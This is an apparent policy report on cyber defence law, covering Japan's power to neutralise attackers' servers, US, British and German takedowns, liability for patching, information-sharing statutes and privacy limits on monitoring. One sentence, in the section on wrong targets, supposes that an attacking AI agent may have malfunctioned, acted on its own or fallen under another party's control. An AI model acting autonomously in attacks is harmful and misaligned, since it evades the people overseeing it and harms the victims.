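Officers enter the server through a vulnerability. A hijacked server probably has one, unless the attackers have since fixed the one they used. The officers list the installed programs, identify those involved in the attack, and then stop or delete them or change settings to lock the attackers out. They may take only measures normally necessary to prevent harm, and they must not needlessly disrupt legitimate business. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* suggests that the authorities could also flood a server with requests until it stops working. The official examples do not include flooding, which would be hard to justify on a hijacked machine because it would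 also cut off the innocent owner.

In urgent cases, such as when traffic that could seriously disable an important computer is already arriving, officers can act without the commission's approval. They must notify the commission promptly, and it can then recommend changes. This exception does not waive the consultation with the foreign minister. Since nearly all the attack traffic comes from foreign addresses, most operations, even urgent ones, will need an answer from the foreign ministry, possibly at night.

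### No confirmed use so far

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers on 31 July to speed up preparations for the October start of active cyber defence, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters* (2026). On the first day, a senior member of the government compared the power to act against attackers' servers to the ability to strike enemy bases, TV Asahi's *Active Cyber Defence Starts Today* (2026) reported. Within weeks, attackers had stolen large amounts of data from Japanese companies.

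On 26 October Takaichi announced that, once the government had established the facts of an attack, it would choose strategically among all its options, including neutralisation, and carry them out (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Meeting on Cybersecurity*, 2026). At a second meeting on 6 November, the government adopted an emergency package with about ¥10 billion from its reserve fund, and Takaichi told the responsible minister to study amending the law to improve intelligence on attacks. The official record of that meeting does not mention a neutralisation operation, and the government had not confirmed one by early December.

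The police and military may have acted against attackers' servers without the public knowing. The web developer Jxck (2026) explains in *What Active Cyber Defence Is and Is Not* that the government does not announce operations and that companies cannot commission them. However, the oversight commission must report to parliament how many approvals the police and the military each sought and received, and how often each acted first and notified the commission later. The public should therefore eventually learn whether the government has used the power, but not against whom.

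The police and military also lack the communications data that should help them find servers, because the power to collect it need not begin until November 2027. Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said in October that the new system might already be obsolete because attackers, unlike defenders, use AI without restrictions (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Tamaki Proposes Amending the Active Cyber Defence Law*, 2026). He proposed a version 2.0. It is early to call the system obsolete after four weeks, but he is right that a six-step procedure was not built for attacks that unfold in minutes.

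### The American military, the FBI and now companies

The United States has acted against attackers' systems for much longer. Since 2018 Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has followed a doctrine of "persistent engagement", which means constantly contesting adversaries and disrupting them in their own networks. Presidents can let the defence secretary approve many such operations, and no judge is involved. During the November 2018 elections Cyber Command cut the internet access of a Russian company known for online propaganda, as President Trump later confirmed. In 2020 it reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware.

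The FBI works under warrants in the United States and usually relies on foreign police for servers abroad. In August 2023 it took over the control system of QakBot, another criminal network, which had infected more than 700,000 computers worldwide, and made the infected machines download a program that uninstalled the malware.

On 12 August 2026 President Trump brought companies into this work with a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). It allows vetted American companies to secretly enter foreign criminals' systems to collect information, and to carry out "Cyber Effects Operations", which disrupt or destroy systems or data.

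A company signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which can demand a bond of at least $1 million that the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. A water utility could then give the company details of a server attacking it, and the company could propose an operation. Two directors, one from each department, must review every proposal and approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has gone beyond its approval, for example by entering an American's computer, must stop and report it.

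The memorandum covers only groups that no foreign government runs, so it would exclude Volt Typhoon. NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not change American anti-hacking law, so a company that hacks outside the programme still risks prosecution. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* traces the idea behind the memorandum to the March 2026 cyber strategy, in which the government promised to "unleash the private sector".

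The directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, and their first status report is due in February 2027. According to Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, much depends on the details of the procedures and on how much risk companies will accept. Another worry is that a company paid by clients to deal with their attackers has a reason to propose many operations, and two directors may struggle to examine each one properly.

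### Britain and Germany

Britain's National Cyber Force, formed in 2020, combines staff from GCHQ, the armed forces and other services. It says it operates every day, but it rarely discloses its targets. In 2023 it said it often tries to make adversaries distrust their own tools and one another, an effect that may last longer than the disruption from losing a server. Ministers authorise its work under intelligence laws, and some warrants also need a senior judge's approval. The National Crime Agency, a police body, led Britain's best-known public takedown, of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024.

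Germany has debated "hackbacks" since at least 2017. The coalition that took office in 2021 rejected them, but Alexander Dobrindt, interior minister since 2025, wants federal agencies to be able to disrupt attackers' infrastructure, including abroad. The constitution makes the 16 states largely responsible for preventing threats to public safety, so critics doubt that federal agencies can be given this power without an amendment.

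The BSI can already order telecoms carriers with more than 100,000 customers to redirect traffic from infected devices or send the devices commands that remove specific malicious software. In December 2024 it had carriers redirect the traffic of about 30,000 digital picture frames and media players that came with malicious software preinstalled. This cut the devices off from their controllers without anyone having to enter a foreign server.

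| Who acts | Who approves | Publicly confirmed use |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese police and military | Oversight commission, after the foreign minister for servers abroad; the prime minister orders the military in | None |
| US Cyber Command | President or defence secretary | Yes, in 2018 |
| FBI | A judge, for machines in the US | Yes, several times |
| US companies under the 2026 memorandum | Two federal directors, in writing | None known |
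| Britain's National Cyber Force | Ministers, with a judge for some warrants | In general terms |
| German carriers, on the BSI's order | BSI | Yes, in 2024 |

### Letting providers act on their own systems

In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), Roberto Baldoni, a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes that governments define in advance the thresholds at which companies may act against an attack, because a company hosting an AI agent can often stop it directly, while a government cannot. Once an attack crosses a threshold, a provider could take narrow, reversible steps on systems it controls, such as revoking access, isolating machines, suspending a running program or switching a system to a safe mode. Public authorities would take over if those steps were not enough, and only a government could authorise entry into an adversary's or a third country's systems.

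The limits would also apply to AI agents that defend networks, which may have to block connections or cancel credentials almost instantly. Baldoni cites Microsoft as an example of what a company can do from its own systems. Hours before Russia's invasion in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software in Ukrainian networks, warned Kyiv and sent out new protections through its security product.

Providers can already suspend customers who break their terms of service, so the proposal would mainly help them act faster. A cloud company that knows the threshold and has permission to act would not have to consult its lawyers first. The proposal would help against some of the attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in November, because a provider can cut off illicitly resold access to its commercial AI model. It would do less against attackers who run an open model on their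 own machines, and nothing about hosting companies that knowingly shelter criminals.

Steps that a provider can reverse may still do lasting harm to its customers. If a cloud company suspends a hijacked account that a clinic uses for appointments, patients may miss appointments even if the company restores the account the next day. The threshold should therefore be higher for suspending a whole account than for cancelling one stolen password.

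Japan is considering a similar role for telecoms carriers. On 20 November, communications ministry officials suggested to an expert panel that carriers might sometimes block connections to stop cyberattacks, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Site Blocking by Carriers May Be Allowed as Necessity* (2026). The carriers would rely on the criminal law's necessity rule, which can excuse an otherwise illegal act that averts a present danger. They could probably cut off a known malicious address faster than the police could enter the server behind it.

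### How long disrupted networks stay down

The case for neutralising attackers' servers depends partly on how soon the attackers recover. The best evidence on this comes from takedowns that police, the military and companies have made public.

| Target | Who acted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, criminal network | Reportedly Cyber Command; Microsoft; autumn 2020 | Kept running until early 2022 |
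| Emotet, criminal network | Police in eight countries, January 2021 | Back after almost ten months |
| QakBot, criminal network | FBI and partners, August 2023 | New campaign after three and a half months |
| LockBit, ransomware group | UK National Crime Agency and partners, February 2024 | New website within a week, but fewer attacks |
| Flax Typhoon's network of hijacked devices, linked to China | FBI, September 2024 | Operators gave it up, according to the FBI |
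| Lumma, password-stealing program | Microsoft and police, May 2025 | Near its old level within about two months |

Most of the groups returned within days or months. Emotet's operators rebuilt their network in November 2021 using computers already infected with TrickBot, which had survived the 2020 operations. Volt Typhoon was rebuilding its network of routers within ten months of the FBI's clean-up.

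Attackers who return after a takedown may not recover fully, however. The National Crime Agency found in May 2024 that LockBit's average monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent since the takedown, and that the number of criminals renting its tools had dropped from 194 to 69. Cambridge University researchers measured the effect more carefully for websites that sell attacks designed to overload a target. They found in 2019 that an FBI operation combining takedowns with arrests had cut such attacks by a third for at least ten weeks, while closing a single site had a briefer effect. The agencies chose which operations to publicise, so the table probably makes takedowns look more effective than they generally are.

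A short interruption can be enough. Cyber Command needed to keep the Russian company offline only around election day. An interruption of a few weeks could give infrastructure operators time to install a patch, but it helps only if they do so. Littleton's firewall went unpatched for longer than almost any takedown in the table would have delayed attackers.

### When many attackers hold the same exploit

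In the BeyondTrust case, disabling one group's servers would have left five others using the same flaw.

Suppose twenty groups hold the same exploit, a government can disable two groups' servers a week, and each group needs three weeks to rebuild. After three weeks, six groups are out of action and fourteen are still attacking. Those numbers then stay the same, because groups return as fast as the government disables others. If AI tools cut rebuilding time to three days, fewer than one group is out of action on average. Patching the flaw protects an operator from the exploit no matter which group uses it.

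In October the cybersecurity headquarters of Japan's ruling party warned of AI "saturation attacks" too numerous for defenders to handle, and its head, Masaaki Taira, called for AI that can defend autonomously (Hung (2026), *LDP Warns of "Eve of Cyber Emergency"*). More staff would allow more operations, but *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* puts the shortage of security specialists for national security work alone in the tens of thousands. Recorded Future expects attackers to favour short-lived servers spread across many hosting companies, which will be hard to detect with Japan's system. These servers may be gone before the commission has read a request to act against them.

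Neutralisation works better when attackers share tools. LockBit rented its tools to nearly 200 criminals, so one operation against it hurt them all. Neutralisation also works well against a single skilled group with access that others lack, such as spies preparing to cut off electricity in a war, because few others could take its place. Such cases are rare and grave, and Japan's procedure looks designed for them. During a surge of ordinary attacks on known flaws, the specialists who carry out these operations would probably prevent more harm by helping operators patch their systems.

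### Wrong targets and innocent owners

Attackers sometimes plant false evidence, as Russian military hackers did when they disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics with software containing code that imitated North Korean tools. In 2019 the British and American governments revealed that another Russian group had taken over an Iranian group's infrastructure and spied on other countries through it, so a government could have wrongly blamed Iran for those intrusions. Baldoni adds that when an AI agent attacks, investigators must also work out whether somebody ordered it to or whether it malfunctioned, acted on its own or fell under somebody else's control.

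Japan's police power reduces the risk from misidentifying an attacker because officers can stop a server that is sending malicious commands without knowing who controls it. The American memorandum carries a greater risk of error because it requires officials to assume that a foreign group is not state-run unless clear intelligence shows that it is. If that assumption is wrong, a private company working for the US government will have broken into another government's systems.

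Even when investigators find the right server, it may belong to an innocent owner, such as a clinic that was hacked. The FBI rehearsed on copies of the routers that Volt Typhoon had hijacked, but officers cannot rehearse on a copy of the clinic's server, and deleting the wrong file could stop the clinic's work. In 2014 a court let Microsoft take over 23 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a small American company whose service criminals were abusing. Microsoft meant to filter out only the malicious traffic, but a technical error also cut off legitimate users. No-IP estimated that about 4 million addresses were affected.

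Japanese officers must normally notify the server's manager afterwards, which at least lets the owner check for damage and fix the vulnerability. The American memorandum's examples of unintended targets are all Americans or systems in the United States, and its public text does not require a company to notify an innocent foreign owner. Attackers may also learn to hide on machines that governments hesitate to touch, such as hospital servers.

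### The objection from sovereignty

Japanese police may violate another country's sovereignty when they alter a server there without its consent. The National Cybersecurity Office accepts this possibility and plans to rely on international legal doctrines such as necessity. Necessity allows a state to break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

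Japan can plead necessity without proving that the country where the server stands is to blame, whereas countermeasures, another legal ground for such acts, require a prior wrong by the state they target. But the "only way" condition is strict. Entering the server does not meet it if the power company could block the server's address or install a patch, or if the hosting company would shut the server down after a phone call. The plea is most convincing when attackers use many addresses, no patch exists and the host does not answer.

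Governments disagree about whether they need a legal justification to enter servers in another country. British attorneys general have argued since 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations below the level of prohibited intervention in another state's affairs. Japan, Germany and France hold that such operations can violate sovereignty. If British and Japanese officers entered the same server in Frankfurt, only the Japanese would think they needed a justification.

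Critics in Japan also object on constitutional grounds. The lawyer Yuichi Kaido called neutralisation an unconstitutional first strike in a 2025 presentation against the bill and compared the law to playing with fire. Japan's constitution renounces war and the use of force, but deleting a malicious program from a router falls far short of an armed attack, and the law frames the power as a police measure against urgent danger. Kaido's warning about escalation is more persuasive when the military takes part, since a foreign government that finds Japanese soldiers in its networks may not care which law authorised them. The anonymous comparison with strikes on enemy bases weakened the government's legal argument.

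The police operations against Emotet and LockBit largely avoided the sovereignty problem because forces in the countries where the servers stood took part. Getting this consent takes time, but allies could agree in advance on conditions and on a contact who is available at any hour. In October Takaichi asked her cybersecurity minister to work closely with allied governments on identifying attackers, and a standing agreement on servers would be a natural extension. Such an agreement would cover hijacked machines in friendly countries, but not servers in countries whose governments protect or employ the attackers.

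## Liability, compensation and confidentiality

Before a power company reports a flaw, installs an emergency patch or lets officials into its network, its lawyer will want answers to four questions. Can anyone sue the company for sharing information about its systems? Can a regulator use that information against the company? Who pays if the government's action breaks something? Is the company liable for a flaw it knew about and did not patch? A lawyer who cannot answer these questions quickly will usually advise waiting, which is risky because attackers now need only days to exploit a flaw.

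### Can anyone sue us for sharing this?

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving threat data in line with the Act, or for monitoring its own network (6 U.S.C. § 1505). Towns that run their own power or water utility, such as Littleton, count as private companies for this purpose and have the same protection.

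Threat data include vulnerabilities. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) lists as examples a software publisher reporting a flaw in its own product and a researcher reporting a way into an industrial control system. The sender must act for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. The whole hard drive of a hacked computer would probably not qualify, but technical traces extracted from it would.

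Companies can share threat information with one another by any route, but when they share it with the government, their protection from lawsuits depends on the channel. CISA's automated feed, web forms and email addresses qualify, as do a company's messages to its own federal regulator about a threat. A company that tells another agency first loses this protection, even if that agency immediately forwards the data to the Department of Homeland Security. It keeps the law's other protections, such as the exemption from antitrust claims when competitors share information.

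Under the EU's NIS2 Directive and Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. Neither these laws nor the American one gives the company immunity for the incident itself.

#### Reports to Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the American clearinghouse for AI-found flaws. At its launch, a senior White House official said that the 2015 law made it possible and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed, according to The Record. The law's definition of threat data does not depend on who or what found a vulnerability, so it covers reports from AI tools as well as from people.

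It is less clear whether reports reach the federal government through an approved channel. K&L Gates warned in July that companies should not assume that a report sent through a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government. This has been less of a concern since September, when CISA began hosting the disclosure platform itself, because a form on a CISA website is an approved channel. But Gold Eagle also has its own intake system, and the Treasury leads the programme. The President could settle the matter by designating the Treasury as a second agency to run an official channel, which the U.S. Code allows after 30 days' notice to Congress. He could not choose the Defense Department or the NSA.

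Until then, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises participants to consider supplementing the statute with contract terms. K&L Gates also points to an older programme for protected critical infrastructure information, which does not expire with the 2015 law. The programme exempts validated submissions from public-records requests and keeps them away from regulators.

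Independent researchers have weaker protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

#### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 law's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and the law lapsed for six weeks. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*). After another lapse of a few days, a funding bill enacted on 3 February renewed it until 30 September 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).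 The protections will lapse again on that date unless Congress renews them.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal of the law only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the past conduct of the agency CISA and has little to do with the law's contents. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law and has sponsored two bills to renew it through 2035, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). One of the bills would also have protected companies retroactively for the first lapse.

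The Trump administration wants a simple extension of the information-sharing law. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. The House version of the bill contains the renewal, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). A new committee chair could break the deadlock in 2027, but only after the December deadline.

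Observers disagree about how much harm a lapse does. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that without the law companies may share less, and that the market for security firms that protect other companies may collapse. Michael Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". The lapses so far were short and companies expected a renewal, so his experience is weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do. He did think the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share, which matters for Gold Eagle because it needs new participants.

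Renewing the law unchanged would leave some gaps. The Congressional Research Service points out that the law does not specifically address AI, and that its definitions do not explicitly cover operational technology or edge devices such as home routers. The departments' guidance treats industrial control systems as covered, but it does not have the force of law. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

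### Can the regulator use it against us?

Under the 2015 law, when a company shares threat data, no federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. Regulators may, however, use the data to help write new security rules. The government may also use it to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. The government must withhold the data from public-records requests, and a company does not waive legal privilege by sharing it.

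These limits apply only to the shared data. An inspector who later finds the same unpatched firewall during an ordinary audit can still act on it. Voluntary reports also do not satisfy mandatory reporting duties, so a pipeline company that has sent threat data to CISA must still file its required incident report.

Australia adopted similar limits in late 2024. Officials had found that hacked companies brought in lawyers and then told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) little, for fear that anything they said would reach a regulator. ASD and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the government's response to major incidents, may now use information a victim volunteers only for listed purposes, such as helping the victim and warning others. They may not pass it on for civil or regulatory enforcement against the victim, and it is generally inadmissible against the victim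 in court. Criminal investigations are an exception. Ministers described this as limited use rather than a safe harbour, because a regulator can still demand the same facts under its own powers.

The British equivalent rests partly on a 2023 agreement between the NCSC and the UK's data protection regulator that the NCSC would not pass on what a victim tells it in confidence without the victim's consent. The regulator also said it would consider reducing fines for organisations that work with the NCSC. Incident reports under the new bill will go to both the NCSC and the regulator, so the agreement will protect only what a victim adds voluntarily.

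NIS2 has no general rule against authorities using a company's report in enforcement against it. In some member states, the authority that receives the report can also fine the company. Japan relies on secrecy instead. Members of the council through which ministers share information with operators must keep that information confidential, and leaking it is a crime. These rules protect a company from embarrassment and from competitors, but do little to protect it from the ministry that regulates it.

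The Australian rule seems best suited to a surge. It covers the first hours of an incident, when a victim knows least and is most likely to say something it will regret, but still lets the regulator investigate later. The American rule offers similar protection for information about vulnerabilities, but only while Congress keeps the law in force.

### Who pays if the government's action breaks something?

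Governments commonly give operators immunity from lawsuits over complying with government orders, but rarely compensate them for their losses.

In Australia, section 35AW of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* protects an operator, its staff and its contractors from damages claims over anything they do in good faith to comply with an action direction, an order that a minister can authorise in a serious incident. Customers who would otherwise have sued must bear the loss themselves. The part of the act that contains these powers does not appear to set up a compensation scheme.

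In the United States, an operator that breaks a federal reliability standard to obey the Energy Secretary's order in a grid security emergency commits no violation. The federal energy regulator can also let the operator recover substantial costs from customers through electricity rates. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims against the federal government over officials' policy judgements and over misrepresentation. These exceptions probably cover most bad security advice.

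Japan's active cyber defence laws do not seem to include a compensation scheme either. A company or server owner would rely on the State Redress Act of 1947, which makes the state pay when an official exercising public power unlawfully causes harm, deliberately or through negligence. An officer who follows the procedure and still damages a server has probably done nothing unlawful. Foreign victims can claim only if their own country would compensate a Japanese victim in the same way, which is a serious limit because the power is aimed mostly at servers abroad.

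#### An urgent patch causes an outage

Suppose a national cyber agency warns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a common firewall and advises power companies to install the maker's patch within three days. One company skips its usual month of testing. The patch stops the company's control centre from communicating with its substations, and 200,000 homes lose power for six hours. Customers lose $30 million in spoiled goods and missed work, and the company spends $2 million on repairs.

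| | United States | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company followed official advice | No immunity; customers usually have to prove gross negligence | No immunity; in the national electricity market, customers have to prove negligence or bad faith | No immunity; customers generally have to show that the company was at fault |
| The company obeyed an official order | In a declared grid emergency, no breach of federal power rules, and possible cost recovery | Immunity from damages if it acted in good faith | Ministers have no power to order a patch |
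| The company claims against the government | Almost certainly fails | A discretionary payment for defective advice is possible | Succeeds only if an official acted unlawfully and was at fault |

In the first case, American lawyers disagree about whether the 2015 law protects a company that deploys defensive measures. Wiley Rein says it does. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) that the liability protection does not cover operating such measures. WilmerHale's reading fits the text better, because section 1505 lists only monitoring, sharing and receiving. The power company is therefore protected when it receives the advice but not when it follows it.

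A utility's best defence is the limit on liability in its supply terms, which state regulators commonly approve. After the New York blackout of 1977, courts let customers recover from Consolidated Edison only for gross negligence. The state's highest court also rejected the claim of a tenant who fell on a dark staircase, because he had no contract with the company for lighting there. Following a government warning would be good evidence of reasonable care, but federal standards require the most important control centres to test changes before using them live where technically feasible, so rushing a change could break a rule.

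Oddly, an Australian company that follows ASD's advice at once cannot get the immunity, while one that refuses until the minister orders it to act can, because a minister can authorise an action direction only if the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. The compliant company could apply for a payment under a federal scheme for people harmed by defective administration, which can include incorrect official advice. But the payment is at the agency's discretion, and here the advice was correct and the patch was at fault.

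In all three countries the company would then turn to the maker of the firewall, whose licence probably caps what it owes. For example, in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's claim of gross negligence proceed, because such caps do not usually cover gross negligence.

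Liability can discourage operators from patching, because customers can trace an outage to the company's decision to patch but will blame attackers for an intrusion through an unpatched flaw. Governments could counter this by giving limited immunity to operators that promptly install patches for a short official list of exploited flaws, provided they have a working backup and a way to reverse the change. Customers would still bear the loss when a patch fails, so a fair scheme would also need a fund to compensate them.

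### Are we liable for a flaw we knew about and did not patch?

The 2015 law creates no duty to act on a warning, but it does not excuse a utility from ordinary duties of care. In March 2017 the US government warned companies about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites. The credit agency Equifax passed the warning to its staff but left one system unpatched, and attackers took the data of about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle government and consumer claims. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it would pursue those that did not take reasonable steps to fix the newly discovered Log4j flaw. The commission has little authority over publicly owned utilities, however.

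AI scanning makes this question harder because each scan produces a written list of known flaws. Sharing the list with the government neither waives nor creates legal privilege, so people suing after an attack can usually demand the company's own copy. Shane Barney, the former security chief at a US immigration agency, pointed to the SolarWinds case in an interview with GovCIO Media & Research. After Russian spies hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software, the US securities regulator sued the company and its security chief in 2023, quoting internal messages about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025, but many security chiefs still concluded that writing problems down was dangerous.

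The EU penalises operators for failing to manage risk rather than for individual unpatched flaws, so an operator with 300 known flaws can defend itself by showing that it ranked them sensibly and fixed the worst first. Under NIS2, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for more strictly regulated organisations, and €7 million or 1.4 percent for the rest. The British bill, as introduced, would allow fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of turnover, and up to 10 percent for defying a minister's direction. In Japan, a designated operator that ignores an order to register its systems or report an incident risks a fine of up to ¥2 million, little more than €10,000.

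NIS2 also requires member states to ensure that the senior managers who approve and supervise security measures can be held liable for breaches. Germany's version makes them liable to their own company, under ordinary company law, for damage they culpably cause. Customers who lose power cannot sue the chief executive on this basis, but shareholders or an insolvency administrator can press the company to do so. The threat of liability probably does more to get security budgets approved than to recover money.

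### Should software makers pay?

Most software licences disclaim responsibility for flaws, so the operator and its customers bear losses that the maker could have prevented more cheaply. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration proposed making companies liable for selling insecure software, with a safe harbour for those that follow good development practices, but Congress did not act on the proposal.

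AI has strengthened the case for holding software makers liable for defects by making flaws easier to find. When finding them took scarce experts, a maker could reasonably say that nobody could have known about a defect. A commercial firm that never looks now has a poor excuse, because the British government's pilot found flaws in its own code for about £32 each in model costs.

The EU has gone further than the United States. In addition to the fines under the Cyber Resilience Act, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation without proving negligence. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. But only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. The power company in the example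 could not use the directive against the firewall maker and would have to rely on its contract.

Makers argue that they cannot fix every flaw AI finds. Suppose two makers each have 500 flaws in their products. One scans its code, finds all 500 and patches the 200 most dangerous within three months. The other never scans. If the law holds makers liable only for known flaws they left unpatched, the first could be sued over 300 flaws and the second over none, although the first one's customers are much safer. Holding makers liable whether or not they knew about a flaw would remove this penalty for scanning, but it could make even careful firms liable for more flaws than their engineers can fix.

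Open-source maintainers have a stronger objection. They give their code away under "as is" licences and often work unpaid. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that many say they have been overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate. In 2025 the volunteer who maintained libxml2, a widely used software component, announced that he would no longer keep security reports secret while he worked on a patch, because companies that relied on his work expected a service they did not pay for. If maintainers were liable for slow patches, it would be sensible for them to stop, and operators would be left running the same code with nobody to fix it.

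In 2023 open-source foundations warned that the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act would drive developers away, and lawmakers largely accepted this argument. The final text excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially. It also sets lighter duties for non-profit foundations that support free software, and exempts them from fines. The Product Liability Directive excludes non-commercial free software too, but a company that builds a free component into a product it sells is liable for defects in that component.

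Sellers should bear the duty, but what it requires also matters when flaws are found faster than they are patched. A workable rule would require commercial makers to search their products for flaws, fix exploited and high-risk ones within set deadlines, and tell customers how to protect themselves from the rest. Makers that did so would be protected from damages claims over the remaining flaws. The duty would give sellers a reason to pay the volunteers who maintain components in their products, or to write patches and give them to those volunteers.

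## Privacy, secrecy and independent oversight

The legal protections that encourage companies to share threat data do little for the people whose messages cross those companies' networks. A log that helps a water utility find an intruder also contains data about its customers, staff and suppliers. Most countries therefore limit what the state may collect for defence and require someone outside the collecting agency to check what it collects.

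### What defensive monitoring collects

A monitoring device at the edge of a network typically writes one short record for each connection, listing the addresses of the two computers, the start time, the duration, the amount of data sent and a number that indicates the type of service. These records are metadata, meaning data about a communication rather than its content. Metadata is often enough to expose an intruder. If a computer that controls pumps normally sends its maker a few kilobytes a day, but one night sends four gigabytes to an unknown address, an analyst can raise the alarm without reading any of the data.

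Other attacks show up only in the content, such as a malicious program attached to an email. The US government's EINSTEIN system has compared civilian federal agencies' traffic with known attack patterns and could keep messages that matched. Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so monitoring between two networks usually reveals little more than metadata. But an operator can decrypt traffic at its own firewall and inspect everything.

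Metadata alone can reveal a great deal about a person. A home that connects to an addiction clinic's video service for 50 minutes every Tuesday evening probably houses a patient. In a study published in 2016, Stanford University researchers tested how much telephone metadata reveals, using call and text logs, without any content, from more than 800 volunteers. They inferred that one volunteer had an irregular heartbeat from calls to a cardiology practice, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor.

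A year of connection records that officials can search by address may show a person's doctor, employer, religion and sleeping hours, even though a single record reveals almost nothing. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* reports that critics ask how far a government can analyse addresses and access logs before they amount to personal information. It adds that AI pattern-recognition tools make that boundary even less clear. The rules on how long an agency keeps the data and what it may search for therefore matter as much as the ban on reading messages.

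### Japan's secrecy of communications

Article 21 of Japan's constitution forbids the state to violate the secrecy of any means of communication. Japanese officials and courts have long read this to cover who contacted whom and when, as well as the content of a communication. American constitutional law gives such metadata much weaker protection. An employee of a Japanese carrier who looks up a customer's connections without a legal ground can go to prison, so the government needed a statute before it could collect address records for defence.

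The Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act of 2025 provides that ground, but its collection chapters are not yet in force. The government must bring them into force within two and a half years of the act's publication on 23 May 2025, and Recorded Future gives the date as 23 November 2027. Nihon Jiji Shimbun has explained, article by article, what the government may do once the chapters take effect.

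Japan's government can collect communications data in two ways. It can sign an agreement with an infrastructure operator, such as a power or railway company, and receive data on communications to which the operator is a party. It can also have traffic copied from equipment that links Japan with other countries and sent to its own computers. The government only has to notify the oversight commission of an agreement, but it needs the commission's approval before it copies traffic.

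| Traffic | Can the government keep it for analysis? |
|---|---|
| From abroad into Japan | Yes, under an agreement, or by copying if it suspects use in an attack |
| Between foreign countries, through Japan | Yes, by copying |
| From Japan to abroad | Only by copying, if it suspects use in an attack |
| Within Japan | No |

Some press reports differ from the last row. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) stated in March that the government would also monitor communications within Japan. The statute does not allow this, as the agency itself reported in November.

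#### Filtering by machine

Software must filter data collected under agreements, or from traffic passing through Japan, before any person sees it. The software uses at least two criteria, such as an address or a command linked to attacks, and the government must immediately delete whatever does not match. Officials replace personally identifying details in the remaining data, such as email addresses, with codes.

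Requiring records to match two criteria can greatly reduce the number of harmless ones that analysts see. If each criterion wrongly matches one harmless record in a thousand, and the errors are unrelated, only one in a million will match both. Out of ten billion records a day, analysts would still see 10,000 harmless ones. In practice the errors will sometimes be related, because a popular cloud server can host both an attacker's program and a harmless website.

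The law distinguishes foreign from domestic traffic by the addresses of the equipment, which may not match where the users are. Traffic from an Osaka resident who reaches her electricity company's website through a foreign privacy service therefore appears foreign, while traffic from someone abroad who attacks the company through a hijacked router in Osaka appears domestic.

#### The oversight commission

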